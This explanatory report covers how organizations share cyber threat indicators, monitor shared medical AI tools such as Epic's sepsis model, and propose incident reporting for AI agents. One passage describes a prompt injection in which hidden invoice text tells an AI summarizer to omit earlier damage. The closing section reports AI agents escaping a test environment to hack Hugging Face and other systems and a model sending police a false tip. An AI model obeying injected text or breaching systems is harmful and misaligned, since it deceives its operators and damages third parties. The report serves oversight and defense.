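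The regulator can use these reports to open an investigation into a particular company, which the PARTS studies are not designed for. The reports also show that a system was in use, whereas PARTS can estimate how much a feature reduces crashes but cannot tell whether it was on. But calculating a crash rate from the reports would require the number of miles driven with the system on, and the order does not require companies to report their mileage. California does require this for cars being tested on its roads.

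## How companies share cyberattack information

Airline benchmarks can take three to six months to arrive, which would be far too slow for a company under cyberattack. An attacker who gets into one insurer with a malicious file may try the same file on the other 49 that afternoon. Security teams therefore send one another indicators first and explain the attack in full later. Indicators are short technical patterns that identify an attack, such as the address of a malicious website or the fingerprint of a malicious file.

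### Information sharing and analysis centers

Many companies exchange indicators through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), usually a private body that serves one industry. The US government began encouraging industries to create these centers in 1998, and financial companies opened theirs, FS-ISAC, the next year. Hospitals, electric utilities, airlines and carmakers now have their own. Organizing by industry makes sense because an attacker who defrauds one bank will often try the same method on another.

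A member that discovers an attack sends the center a description, with or without its name. Analysts check the description, take out details that would identify the victim, add anything they know from other members and send an alert to all members. The center is a trusted third party, as MITRE is for the airlines, but it holds much less data because members keep the logs, emails and customer files in which they found the attack.

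### One malicious file, from the first victim to the rest

Suppose a claims examiner at an insurance company opens an attachment that looks like a repair invoice, and it installs software that steals passwords. The company's security team finds the file and computes its hash, a string of characters that a standard formula produces from the file's contents. With SHA-256, a widely used formula, the hash is 64 characters long. Every exact copy of the file has the same hash, and in practice no other file does. Nobody can recover the invoice's text or the insurer's name from the hash.

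The team then describes the file in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format that security software can read. A simplified entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the false invoice |
|---|---|
| Pattern to look for | A file with this SHA-256 hash |
| Meaning | Software that steals passwords |
| Valid | March 3 to June 3 |
| Confidence | 90 out of 100 |
| Who may see it | Members of the insurers' ISAC |

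A companion standard, TAXII, governs how servers exchange these entries. The other insurers' systems regularly check the center's server, download the new entry and pass it to the software that scans incoming email. If the false invoice reaches a second insurer an hour later, the scanner can delete it before anyone opens it, even if nobody there has read the entry or understands the attack.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service for sharing cyber threat indicators. According to the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), AIS checks each indicator for personal information before forwarding it to all participants, and names the sender only with the sender's consent.

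Companies can also share without a central server. MISP, a free open-source platform, lets each organization run its own server and record attacks there. The owner of a record decides whether it stays on that server, goes to other members of the same community, or also goes to connected communities, and the servers synchronize only what the owner releases. The first insurer could share the file's hash and keep the list of infected computers to itself. As in a distributed data network, the full records stay with their owners, but each member chooses what to send instead of answering a common query.

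MISP users can also record a "sighting" when they encounter an indicator that someone else shared. If ten of the 50 insurers report sightings of the false invoice, the others know that the attack is spreading. But nobody can calculate what share of scanned attachments were the false invoice, because the insurers don't report how many they scanned without finding it.

Under the Traffic Light Protocol, senders label information to show how far recipients may share it. Red restricts it to the people who received it directly. Amber also allows sharing within their organization and with clients who need it, while a stricter version of amber excludes clients. Green allows sharing within the wider security community but not in public, and clear allows anyone to see it. The labels rely on trust, since no technical control prevents a recipient from forwarding a red message.

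A hash is precise but easy to evade. If the attacker changes a single character in the false invoice, the new file has a different hash and the scanners let it through. Security teams therefore also share features that take more work to change, such as the server that receives the stolen passwords or the method the software uses to hide. These stay useful longer, but it is harder to write a rule that recognizes them without also blocking harmless activity.

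### What the 2015 Act protects

A company's lawyers may object to sending even a hash to competitors or the government. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 resolves most of these objections. The table summarizes its main protections.

| The company's worry | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| Someone will sue over the sharing | Courts must promptly dismiss the lawsuit if the sharing followed the Act's rules |
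| Cooperation with competitors will break antitrust law | Companies may exchange threat information and help one another investigate, but not exchange prices, customer lists or competitive plans |
| Outsiders will get the information from the government | Freedom of information laws do not apply to it, and the company keeps its trade secret protection and legal privilege |
| A regulator will use it against the company | Agencies may not use it to regulate the company's lawful activity, though it may inform new cybersecurity rules |

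The Act also overrides conflicting federal and state laws, including privacy laws. In return, companies may share only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", such as a filter that blocks the false invoice, and only to protect information systems or the data on them. Before sharing, they must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. They must keep what they receive secure and follow any lawful restrictions the sender has placed on it.

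These conditions favor small extracts over large collections of records. The Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice warn that the Act may not cover bulk network logs or the entire contents of a hacked computer's hard drive. The company would have to extract the indicators first.

The legal protection also depends on where a company sends the information. A company that sends an indicator to an ISAC under the Act's rules stays protected even if the ISAC later mishandles it. A company that shares with the government gets protection from lawsuits mainly by using the Department of Homeland Security's channels, which include AIS, or by telling its own federal regulator. If it sends a new indicator straight to the FBI, it gets the Act's other protections but not protection from lawsuits.

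The protection covers only the sharing, so customers whose passwords the attacker stole could still sue the insurer over the breach. The Act also does not require companies to share information or act on a warning, so an insurer that ignored the alert about the false invoice would not violate it.

### A law that keeps expiring

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on September 30, 2025. Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm DWT, covers the first two renewals.

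| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| September 30 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | Renewed |
| January 30 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| From February 3, 2026 | Renewed until September 30, 2026 |

A stopgap funding bill then moved the information-sharing law's expiry date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On November 1, 35 business groups asked Congress to add a ten-year extension to the annual defense bill. The House version of that bill included a ten-year extension, but the Senate version did not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

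The dispute is only loosely connected to threat sharing. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, will not support a long extension without a provision that stops the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is partly about past work by the agency CISA, which has the same initials as the Act.

The lapses offer a rough test of how much companies depend on these protections. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warned that companies might share less without the protections. But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence, told Roll Call in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations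 from starting to share or sharing more.

This is one person's impression, and one lapse lasted only about six weeks and the other a few days. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the law, and one Senate bill would have made the protections retroactive. The Act may also matter most when a company is deciding whether to join an exchange. Once members have signed agreements and connected their servers, a short lapse gives them little reason to disconnect. An AI network might therefore need firm legal protection most at the start, when it has the least track record to reassure its members.

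Some of the legal risk was small even before the Act. In 2014, the US antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

### Who contributes, and how useful it is

The best figures on participation come from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG), who audits AIS every two years. The table uses data from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

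| Year | Organizations taking part in AIS | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The volume shared depends much more on one or two large contributors than on the number of participants. Between 2020 and 2021, half of the participants left, but the volume fell by only 18%. The volume then collapsed in 2022, when one federal participant that had shared about 9 million items stopped sharing. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one private cybersecurity platform, which supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the federal one.

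That platform passes on data from its own customers, so its indicators probably reflect the experience of many companies. But if it left, AIS would lose most of its content again. Most participants contribute little by comparison, and an organization can benefit from the service without contributing anything.

DHS OIG partly blames CISA's weak recruitment for the fall in membership. Membership figures understate how many organizations receive the indicators, because some get them through an ISAC or a commercial security product. Participants the auditors interviewed found the service useful, but only 10 of the 135 contacted gave any feedback. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, roughly four times as much as NASA's reporting system for pilots.

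Recipients can get a large volume of indicators and still be unable to use many of them. According to DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing* (2022), the reported volume more than doubled from 2019 to 2020, but government and private participants told auditors that most indicators came with too little context to help them decide what to do. For example, an internet address with no explanation might belong to an attacker, or to a hosting company's server that an attacker used for one afternoon and that also hosts hundreds of harmless websites.

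Some of that context is withheld for security reasons. CISA can release an indicator from a classified source while keeping the background secret. NASA faced a similar choice when it removed aircraft models from pilots' reports. In both cases, the omitted details might have helped recipients understand the problem.

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a short report from the audit agency of the US Congress, is more favorable. GAO found that policies and actions under the Act contributed positively to sharing, and that companies previously had no readily available way to share threat information with the government. The two assessments are compatible because GAO looked mainly at whether agencies had built the system and followed the law. The system's existence and the number of indicators don't show how many attacks it prevented.

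Commercial services have gaps too. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the indicators that two leading vendors sold to their customers. The two feeds had almost nothing in common, and even for 22 groups of attackers that both vendors tracked, the average overlap was 2.5% to 4%. When an indicator did appear in both feeds, one vendor listed it about a month after the other on average, by which time an attacker could have changed servers many times.

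A small overlap suggests that each vendor sees only a small part of what is happening. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches:

*estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ items on both lists*

If two vendors each list 1,000 indicators and 30 appear on both lists, the estimated total is about 33,000, which would mean each vendor has found about 3% of them. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't change an indicator's chance of being on the other. That is doubtful here because the vendors watch different customers, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. Attackers may also create a new file for each victim, and an indicator for that file would not help anyone else.

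The insurers could use this formula to estimate how many bad summaries they miss. If examiners report four, a search of appeals finds five, and two are on both lists, the estimated total is ten, which means three were missed. The estimate would be very rough with such small numbers, and probably too low, because an obvious omission is more likely to turn up on both lists.

### AI failures that behave like attacks

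Some AI failures are attacks, and security teams could use their existing tools to share information about them. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions to an AI model in material that the model will read. A claimant might add white text on a white background to a repair invoice, telling the insurer's AI summarizing tool to leave out any mention of earlier damage. If one insurer finds this text, it can share the wording so that others can search their files for it immediately. A claimant can easily rephrase the instruction, so a filter that flags all hidden text would probably stay useful longer than one that looks for the exact words.

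Other cases fit even better. An attacker might publish a tampered copy of an open-weight model, and a hash would identify that copy exactly. AI coding assistants sometimes recommend a software package that does not exist, and an attacker can then publish malicious code under that name. This starts as an ordinary AI mistake, but a company can protect itself by blocking the name.

The 2015 Act would probably cover these cases. It defines a cybersecurity threat in terms of an "unauthorized effort" to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or its data. It also covers security vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that could help someone defeat a security control, even if no one has used them.

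When a tool misreads a scanned attachment and leaves a fact out of its summary, by contrast, nobody has made an unauthorized effort, and the flaw does not usually defeat a security control. So insurers that shared details of such failures could not count on the Act's protection from lawsuits or antitrust claims.

The law is less clear about distillation, in which someone sends a model many queries and uses the answers to train a copy. The Act excludes actions that only violate a consumer product's terms of service, and some distillation might fall under that exclusion. Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but that Congress should add definitions for threats such as distillation.

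Even with legal protection, most AI malfunctions would be hard to turn into indicators. A security scanner can recognize the false invoice because its hash is always the same, but a bad summary looks like a good one and omits a different fact each time.

Once someone has worked out the cause, the insurers could share a warning that a certain version of the tool omits facts from scanned attachments. But the warning would also apply to many good summaries. Suppose 5% of the insurers' million files contain scanned attachments, and all 10 of the year's failures are among them. The warning would apply to 50,000 files, of which 49,990 have adequate summaries. If an examiner needs five minutes to check each file, the average insurer would spend about 83 hours a year to catch one failure every five years.

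Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure does and how often it happens. One confirmed case is enough for a security team to block a file that steals passwords. The insurers, however, need a failure rate, which an alert about a single bad summary would not provide. An AI-specific ISAC, which the US government has proposed, could distribute such alerts, but to calculate a rate it would also need members to count the summaries in which nothing went wrong.

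Sharing warnings about AI malfunctions should be easier in one respect, because the warnings can stay useful for longer. Attackers change their methods when defenders start blocking them, so a month's delay can make an indicator useless. The summarizing tool may keep making the same mistake until the developer updates it, so a month-old warning could still be useful to every insurer running that version.

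## Monitoring the same AI tool across many hospitals

Hospitals are closer than most deployers to having a failure rate for a shared AI tool, which security alerts cannot provide. Hundreds of hospitals use the same AI products, and their electronic records often contain both a tool's prediction and what later happened to the patient. But for years hardly anyone compared those records, even for one of the most widely used tools.

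### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies records software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals began using it.

Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

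In 2021, about three years after the release, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on their own hospital's patients. The test covered 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the result as 0.63. According to *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026), the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but caught only a third of the sepsis cases. That is about 6,900 hospitalizations with alerts, of which about 840 involved sepsis, so staff would have to examine eight patients to find one case.

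The two accuracy figures differed largely because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. This method can count a prediction as correct even when staff already know the patient has sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the CDC's and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

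### What a comparison of hospitals would have shown

Unlike the insurers' omitted facts, this failure was common enough for one hospital to measure. But Michigan could not tell from its own records whether the model was weak everywhere or just unsuited to its patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside tests of the model gave AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance, but a hospital that measured 0.83 would have concluded that Epic was right.

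In a later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick people. That warning would have been useful to a large referral hospital before it switched the alerts on. The study used data from 2020 to mid-2022, but Michigan's test shows that at least one hospital had suitable records by late 2019.

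Comparing hospitals can also show whether a sudden change is local. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that when the pandemic began, the number of sepsis alerts per day across the 24 hospitals rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled (1.43 ÷ 0.65 = 2.2). Nurses at Michigan found the load unmanageable, and the hospital paused the alerts. The rise was partly because the remaining patients were sicker, since hospitals had canceled elective surgery. The comparison came out in 2021, too late to help during the first wave, but a weekly count shared among the hospitals could have quickly shown them that they all had the same problem.

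Some faults are almost impossible to see from inside one hospital. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* describes a model built to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from two hospital systems, one where 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia and one where 1.2% did. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from those systems but only 0.815 at a third. The model had partly learned to recognize which hospital an image came from, using cues such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient.

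That shortcut works surprisingly well on pooled data. A rule that ranked each X-ray only by its hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUROC of 0.861. Within either hospital, the rule would give every patient the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5. A coordinating center therefore has another reason to ask for each site's results as well as the total.

### What has changed since

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in November 2022. The first had fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, while the second is trained on each hospital's own past patients.

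The first large test of the new version across several health systems appeared in February 2026, more than three years after its release. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 patient encounters at four systems. The new version outperformed the old one at all four, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. The new version's results were in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

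| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Like the first version, the model was less accurate where sepsis was more common. The alert threshold also varied widely between hospitals. If Emory had copied Michigan's threshold of 14, it would probably have had far more false alarms. Because each hospital trains its copy locally, the hospitals no longer run quite the same model, so a network would have to record how each hospital trained its copy as well as the version number.

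The new version still produces many false alarms. Depending on the hospital, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. The new version also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, this ruled out 30% of the sepsis cases.

Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered antibiotics and a culture, so an alert could make its own prediction look correct by prompting those orders. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the hospitals switched versions, which suggests this effect was small.

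By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organizations still had the original.

### Why device reports miss these failures

The FDA does not review risk prediction tools such as Epic's, according to Coleman and Pencina's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025). Even for the AI products it does review, its reporting system provides little information about their accuracy. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to a database called MAUDE. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions. Clinicians and patients do not have to report anything. In *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (2026), the law professor W. Nicholson Price points out that manufacturers submit almost 97% of all device reports.

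The FDA had authorized about 950 AI devices by August 2024. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 of the AI devices it had cleared to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. That is an average of only about 67 reports a year for the whole field. Two products accounted for 63% of them: a laboratory system that identifies microbes, with 319 reports, and a blood glucose monitor with a phone app, with 275. (The paper also attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but in its own table the top four product categories account for 82%.)

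Like the FDA's drug reports, MAUDE has no denominator, and Babic and colleagues suggest that these two manufacturers may have reported more diligently. Manufacturers classified 91% of the reports as malfunctions, 9% as injuries and two as deaths. In both deaths, the family said the device was not to blame. One injury followed a false negative from a heart scan analysis, but the company traced the mistake to a human analyst, not the software.

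None of the reports gave the location of the event, 32% had no date (compared with 22% for medical devices in general), and 30% did not state the reporter's occupation (compared with 13%). These gaps matter more for AI because its accuracy depends so much on where it is used and who uses it.

Better forms would not solve the main problem, which is that a wrong output often isn't a malfunction. If a tool gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the tool may be working correctly. Babic and colleagues describe a tool that assigns an 80% chance to each of 100 patients when only 30 have the disease. The tool is wrong about the group, but nobody could tell from any single patient's case. And if doctors find a tool useless and ignore it, nobody is likely to report that either.

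Unequal performance is just as hard to spot one case at a time. Suppose a tool for finding bleeding on brain scans misses 5% of bleeds on most scanners but 15% on one type. A hospital that sees 20 bleeds a year on that type would expect three misses instead of one. Even at the normal miss rate, it would see three or more by chance in about one year in 13. Together, fifty such hospitals would expect 150 misses a year instead of 50, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

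Recalls are further evidence that the reports are incomplete. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined devices cleared up to July 2023 and found that 5.8% had been recalled, while only 5.2% had any reported adverse event. Companies must therefore have recalled some devices that had no reported adverse event.

### A registry for radiology AI

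Radiology is well suited to active surveillance because a radiologist normally examines the same image as the AI tool and writes a report. In November 2024, the American College of Radiology, a professional association, launched a registry called Assess-AI to compare the tools' results with radiologists' reports.

The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* explain how the registry works. Software installed at each hospital or clinic collects the AI tool's results, the radiologists' reports, patient demographics and scan details such as the equipment and software version. The site removes identifying information except the scan date, checks the data and sends them to the college. A commercial language model then reads each report and answers a narrow question, such as whether the radiologist found bleeding in the skull. The registry compares that answer with the AI tool's result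 and shows the site how its disagreement rate compares with the rates nationally and at similar sites.

The images stay at the site, but the full text of the de-identified reports goes to the registry, so this is a central registry and not a distributed data network. Participating sites pay from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and imaging locations, and sites new to the college's registries pay a one-time fee of another $500.

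An announcement by the American College of Radiology (2026) lists 12 uses that the registry supports, including detecting blood clots in the lungs, collapsed lungs and broken necks. It does not give the number of participating sites or any results. The registry could probably grow quickly, because thousands of facilities already send data to the college's other registries, according to AHRA, an association of medical imaging managers.

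When the AI tool disagrees with the extracted findings, the tool may be wrong, the radiologist may have missed something, or the language model may have misread the report. If the tool and the radiologists really disagree on 2% of scans, and the language model misreads 1% of reports, about a third of the apparent disagreements would be the language model's mistakes. The college therefore calls the extracted findings a "surrogate" for the truth, and it provides software that sites can use to investigate disagreements locally.

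Agreement between the AI result and the radiologist's report can also mislead, because a radiologist who sees the result before writing the report may accept its mistake, and the registry would count that as a success. The insurers would have the same problem if they compared AI summaries with examiners' decision letters, because an examiner who relied on a summary that omitted a fact would leave it out of the letter too.

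### Hospital consortia

Other groups want to help hospitals evaluate AI tools of every kind. The Coalition for Health AI, a nongovernmental group, proposed a national network of assurance laboratories. These would gather patient data from several health systems, so the data would leave the hospitals. The labs would run AI tools on the data and publish the results, and could keep testing the tools after hospitals adopted them.

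It is not clear who would pay for the laboratories. Coleman and Pencina think it is unrealistic to expect hospitals to pay, and that developers might cover part of the cost if they could later pass it on to customers. Critics fear that wealthy health systems would dominate the laboratories, or that technology companies would fund the bodies that judge their competitors' products.

The Health AI Partnership asks much less of its members, who contribute written experience instead of patient records. It publishes their advice on choosing, installing and monitoring AI tools as guides. These can help a hospital set up its own checks, but they don't provide a combined failure rate.

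Epic has a much larger pool of data than a group of volunteers could easily build. Its Cosmos system collects de-identified patient records from participating health systems and shows clinicians predicted outcomes based on similar patients. Only customers that contribute records can use it. Price worries that Epic will benefit most from this kind of learning, especially since its sepsis model performed unevenly across hospitals.

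### Sending the model to the data

In federated evaluation, each hospital tests a model on its own records and returns only the results. Wong and colleagues' sepsis study worked much like this. Its four health systems, which included nine hospitals, analyzed their records separately and shared no patient data. Because the model was already running at every site, they only had to compare its stored scores with patients' outcomes.

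If the hospitals don't yet have the model, the developer can send each of them a copy. They run it on past patients and count how often it was right. For a fixed alert threshold, each hospital needs to return just four numbers:

| | Patient had the condition | Patient did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Model raised an alert** | Correct alerts | False alarms |
| **Model raised no alert** | Missed cases | Correct silence |

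The coordinating center can add up these numbers and work out, for example, the share of all cases that the model caught:

*correct alerts at all hospitals ÷ (correct alerts + missed cases at all hospitals)*

An AUROC requires more data because it depends on how the model ranks patients across all scores. Each hospital can calculate its own, as in the sepsis study. To calculate one for all hospitals' patients combined, the center needs counts of patients with and without the condition at each score. Many of those counts will be small, which increases the risk of identifying a patient.

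The hospitals must also agree on how to decide who had the condition, because that choice can change the result a great deal, as Epic's billing codes showed. A developer may also not want to hand over its model. Coleman and Pencina suggest secure computing environments that hide the code from the hospital and the patient data from the developer.

Much of the cost falls on the hospitals, which need people who can run the tests and check the results. Price cites an estimate of $90,000 to validate a kidney model and fit it into one hospital's workflow, compared with more than $215,000 to develop it. If 50 hospitals each spent $90,000, the total would be $4.5 million, or about 21 times the cost of development. A shared program and definition should make each test cheaper, but someone still has to examine the disputed cases.

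### Learning from success, or watching only the riskiest tools

Price argues that a network built only to find failures would waste much of what it collects. If a tool works unusually well for one group of patients, or a hospital finds a better way for nurses to respond to the tool's alerts, others should hear about it too. Medicine has long had trouble turning such findings into changes in care. AI could make this easier, because a developer can update a model inside the records system without retraining every doctor who uses it.

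Reporting good results would sometimes take little extra work. A system that already calculates accuracy for each group of patients can report the best figures along with the worst. Changes in how staff work are harder to share, because someone has to describe them. Price suggests grants for this, or Medicare and Medicaid payments that require hospitals to report how they use AI and how well it performs.

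Price would make this sharing mandatory, which might lead hospitals to stop looking for improvements they would have to give away. Price thinks this is unlikely, because hospitals mostly want their tools to work and finding a better workflow costs far less than inventing a drug. That seems right for hospitals, but a developer might be less willing to reveal what makes its product better than a rival's. Price also sees limits to rapid learning, and thinks it is almost certainly a bad idea to let a language model adjust its medical advice every day based on new, unchecked data.

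Coleman and Pencina want monitoring to be voluntary and much narrower. They would focus on devices that could seriously harm patients and whose outputs might change unpredictably, and leave the rest to existing safety reporting. If a device keeps learning after its release, the developer would repeat the original tests after one, three, six and twelve months, then every year. Reusing the same test cases would cost hospitals little. Hospitals would track errors in real use for devices that can give different answers to the same input, such as those built on language models. Coleman and Pencina warn that heavier monitoring would make AI more expensive and increase the advantage of wealthy hospitals.

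The cost argument is persuasive, but the Epic model shows how narrow monitoring could miss a serious problem. Repeating the original tests can detect changes in the model but not in the patients, although Coleman and Pencina would let hospitals add their own test data at extra cost. The first sepsis model had fixed coefficients, so the same inputs always produced the same score. It would have passed the original tests in the spring of 2020, while its alerts were overwhelming nurses. Its fixed coefficients also mean it might not have been monitored more closely unless someone had already spotted another warning sign, such as unrepresentative training data.

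Coleman and Pencina also want hospitals to send combined results to a shared registry, where a hospital with poor results could ask a better one what it does differently. They suggest that malpractice insurers and health plans might help pay for it. A reasonable compromise between the two proposals would be to collect basic counts for every tool whose outcomes are already in the records, and to review individual cases, which is expensive, only for the tools that could do the most harm.

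### The FDA's position

As of early 2026, the FDA encouraged developers to monitor their AI devices but generally did not require it. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that they submit a monitoring plan when they apply to sell a device, and notes that the agency may require one in some cases, including for high-risk devices. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comments on how to measure how well AI devices perform in real use, including how to detect a decline.

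The FDA also lets developers submit a plan for future product changes with their original application, and then make those changes without another review. The agency had not yet authorized any device that changes its own parameters automatically. By January 2026 it had authorized more than 1,350 AI devices, each of which might perform differently from one hospital to the next.

The FDA can order a company to study a device already on sale, but only in certain circumstances, and it lacks the staff to do this on a large scale. Robert Califf, then its commissioner, said in 2024 that the agency could not monitor medical AI on its own and that health systems and professional societies would have to get very involved. Price notes that health insurers rarely reimburse hospitals for continuous monitoring, so poorer hospitals may be unable to do it and richer ones have little financial reason to.

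## Incident sharing for AI agents and frontier models

Hospitals mostly monitor tools that make predictions, while companies and governments have been working on how to share information about AI agents, which take actions on computer systems with little supervision, and frontier models, the most capable ones available. Much of this work followed a single incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

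### Who knew about the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had the agents' records, and Hugging Face had the traces the agents left on its servers. Everyone else depended on what the two companies disclosed. OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, says such voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

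News of the breach also led developers to quickly identify similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, according to Matias and Zhang (2026) in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. The evidence had presumably been in those firms' records for some time, but they had not known what to look for.

California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. This is probably because the state's law, SB 53, defines a "critical safety incident" in terms of death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk, and the breach injured nobody. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) calls the definition narrow and concludes that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met it so far.

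Companies have been slow to disclose other incidents. When an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, the company waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and Google told the public almost two months later, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

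Sometimes the developer doesn't know about an incident either. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police while the company was testing it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident could have shortened only the time between detecting the false tip and telling the police.

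### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On August 4, 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies, published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The pilot Gabriel Accascina wanted to model this exchange on the aviation reporting system ASRS. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the organizations whose staff wrote the draft. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, is collecting comments on the draft.

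SAFE would be a trusted third party whose members would include deployers. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* reports that the draft also invites AI developers, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". The alliance had more than 120 member organizations when it published the plan.

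Members would have to report an incident if an AI system did any of the following:

- accessed or exploited someone else's system without authorization
- breached confidential information
- kept probing a live system after its operator suspected that this was unauthorized

They would also report certain near misses. The duty to report would apply regardless of the agent's reasons. Some agents have attacked real systems while apparently believing they were in a simulation. Under the draft, such a belief could help explain an incident but would not exempt it from reporting.

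Suppose one of the 50 insurers uses an agent to check repair invoices. On a Monday, staff discover that the agent found a repair shop's password in an email, logged in to the shop's billing system and copied a claimant's file into it. The table shows what the insurer would do under the draft, including a deadline, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, for notifying customers.

| When | What the insurer would do |
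|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the repair shop |
| By Thursday (72 hours) | Tell the claimant, if the exposure is credible |
| By Friday (four business days) | Send SAFE a confidential report |
| Within 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, if security, legal and investigative constraints allow |
| Within 90 days | Provide an update on the fix |

The insurer would also have to preserve evidence, including the agent's prompts, a trace of its steps, the tools it used, and its permissions and credentials. These records could show why the agent did what it did, which a written report often can't. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compares the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder and wants security experts to have access to its data after an incident.

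Boitano also says that SAFE follows the model of ASRS, which collects written accounts, not flight recordings. SAFE could learn more from each incident by combining the two kinds of evidence, but its members would have to reveal more than pilots do when they report to ASRS.

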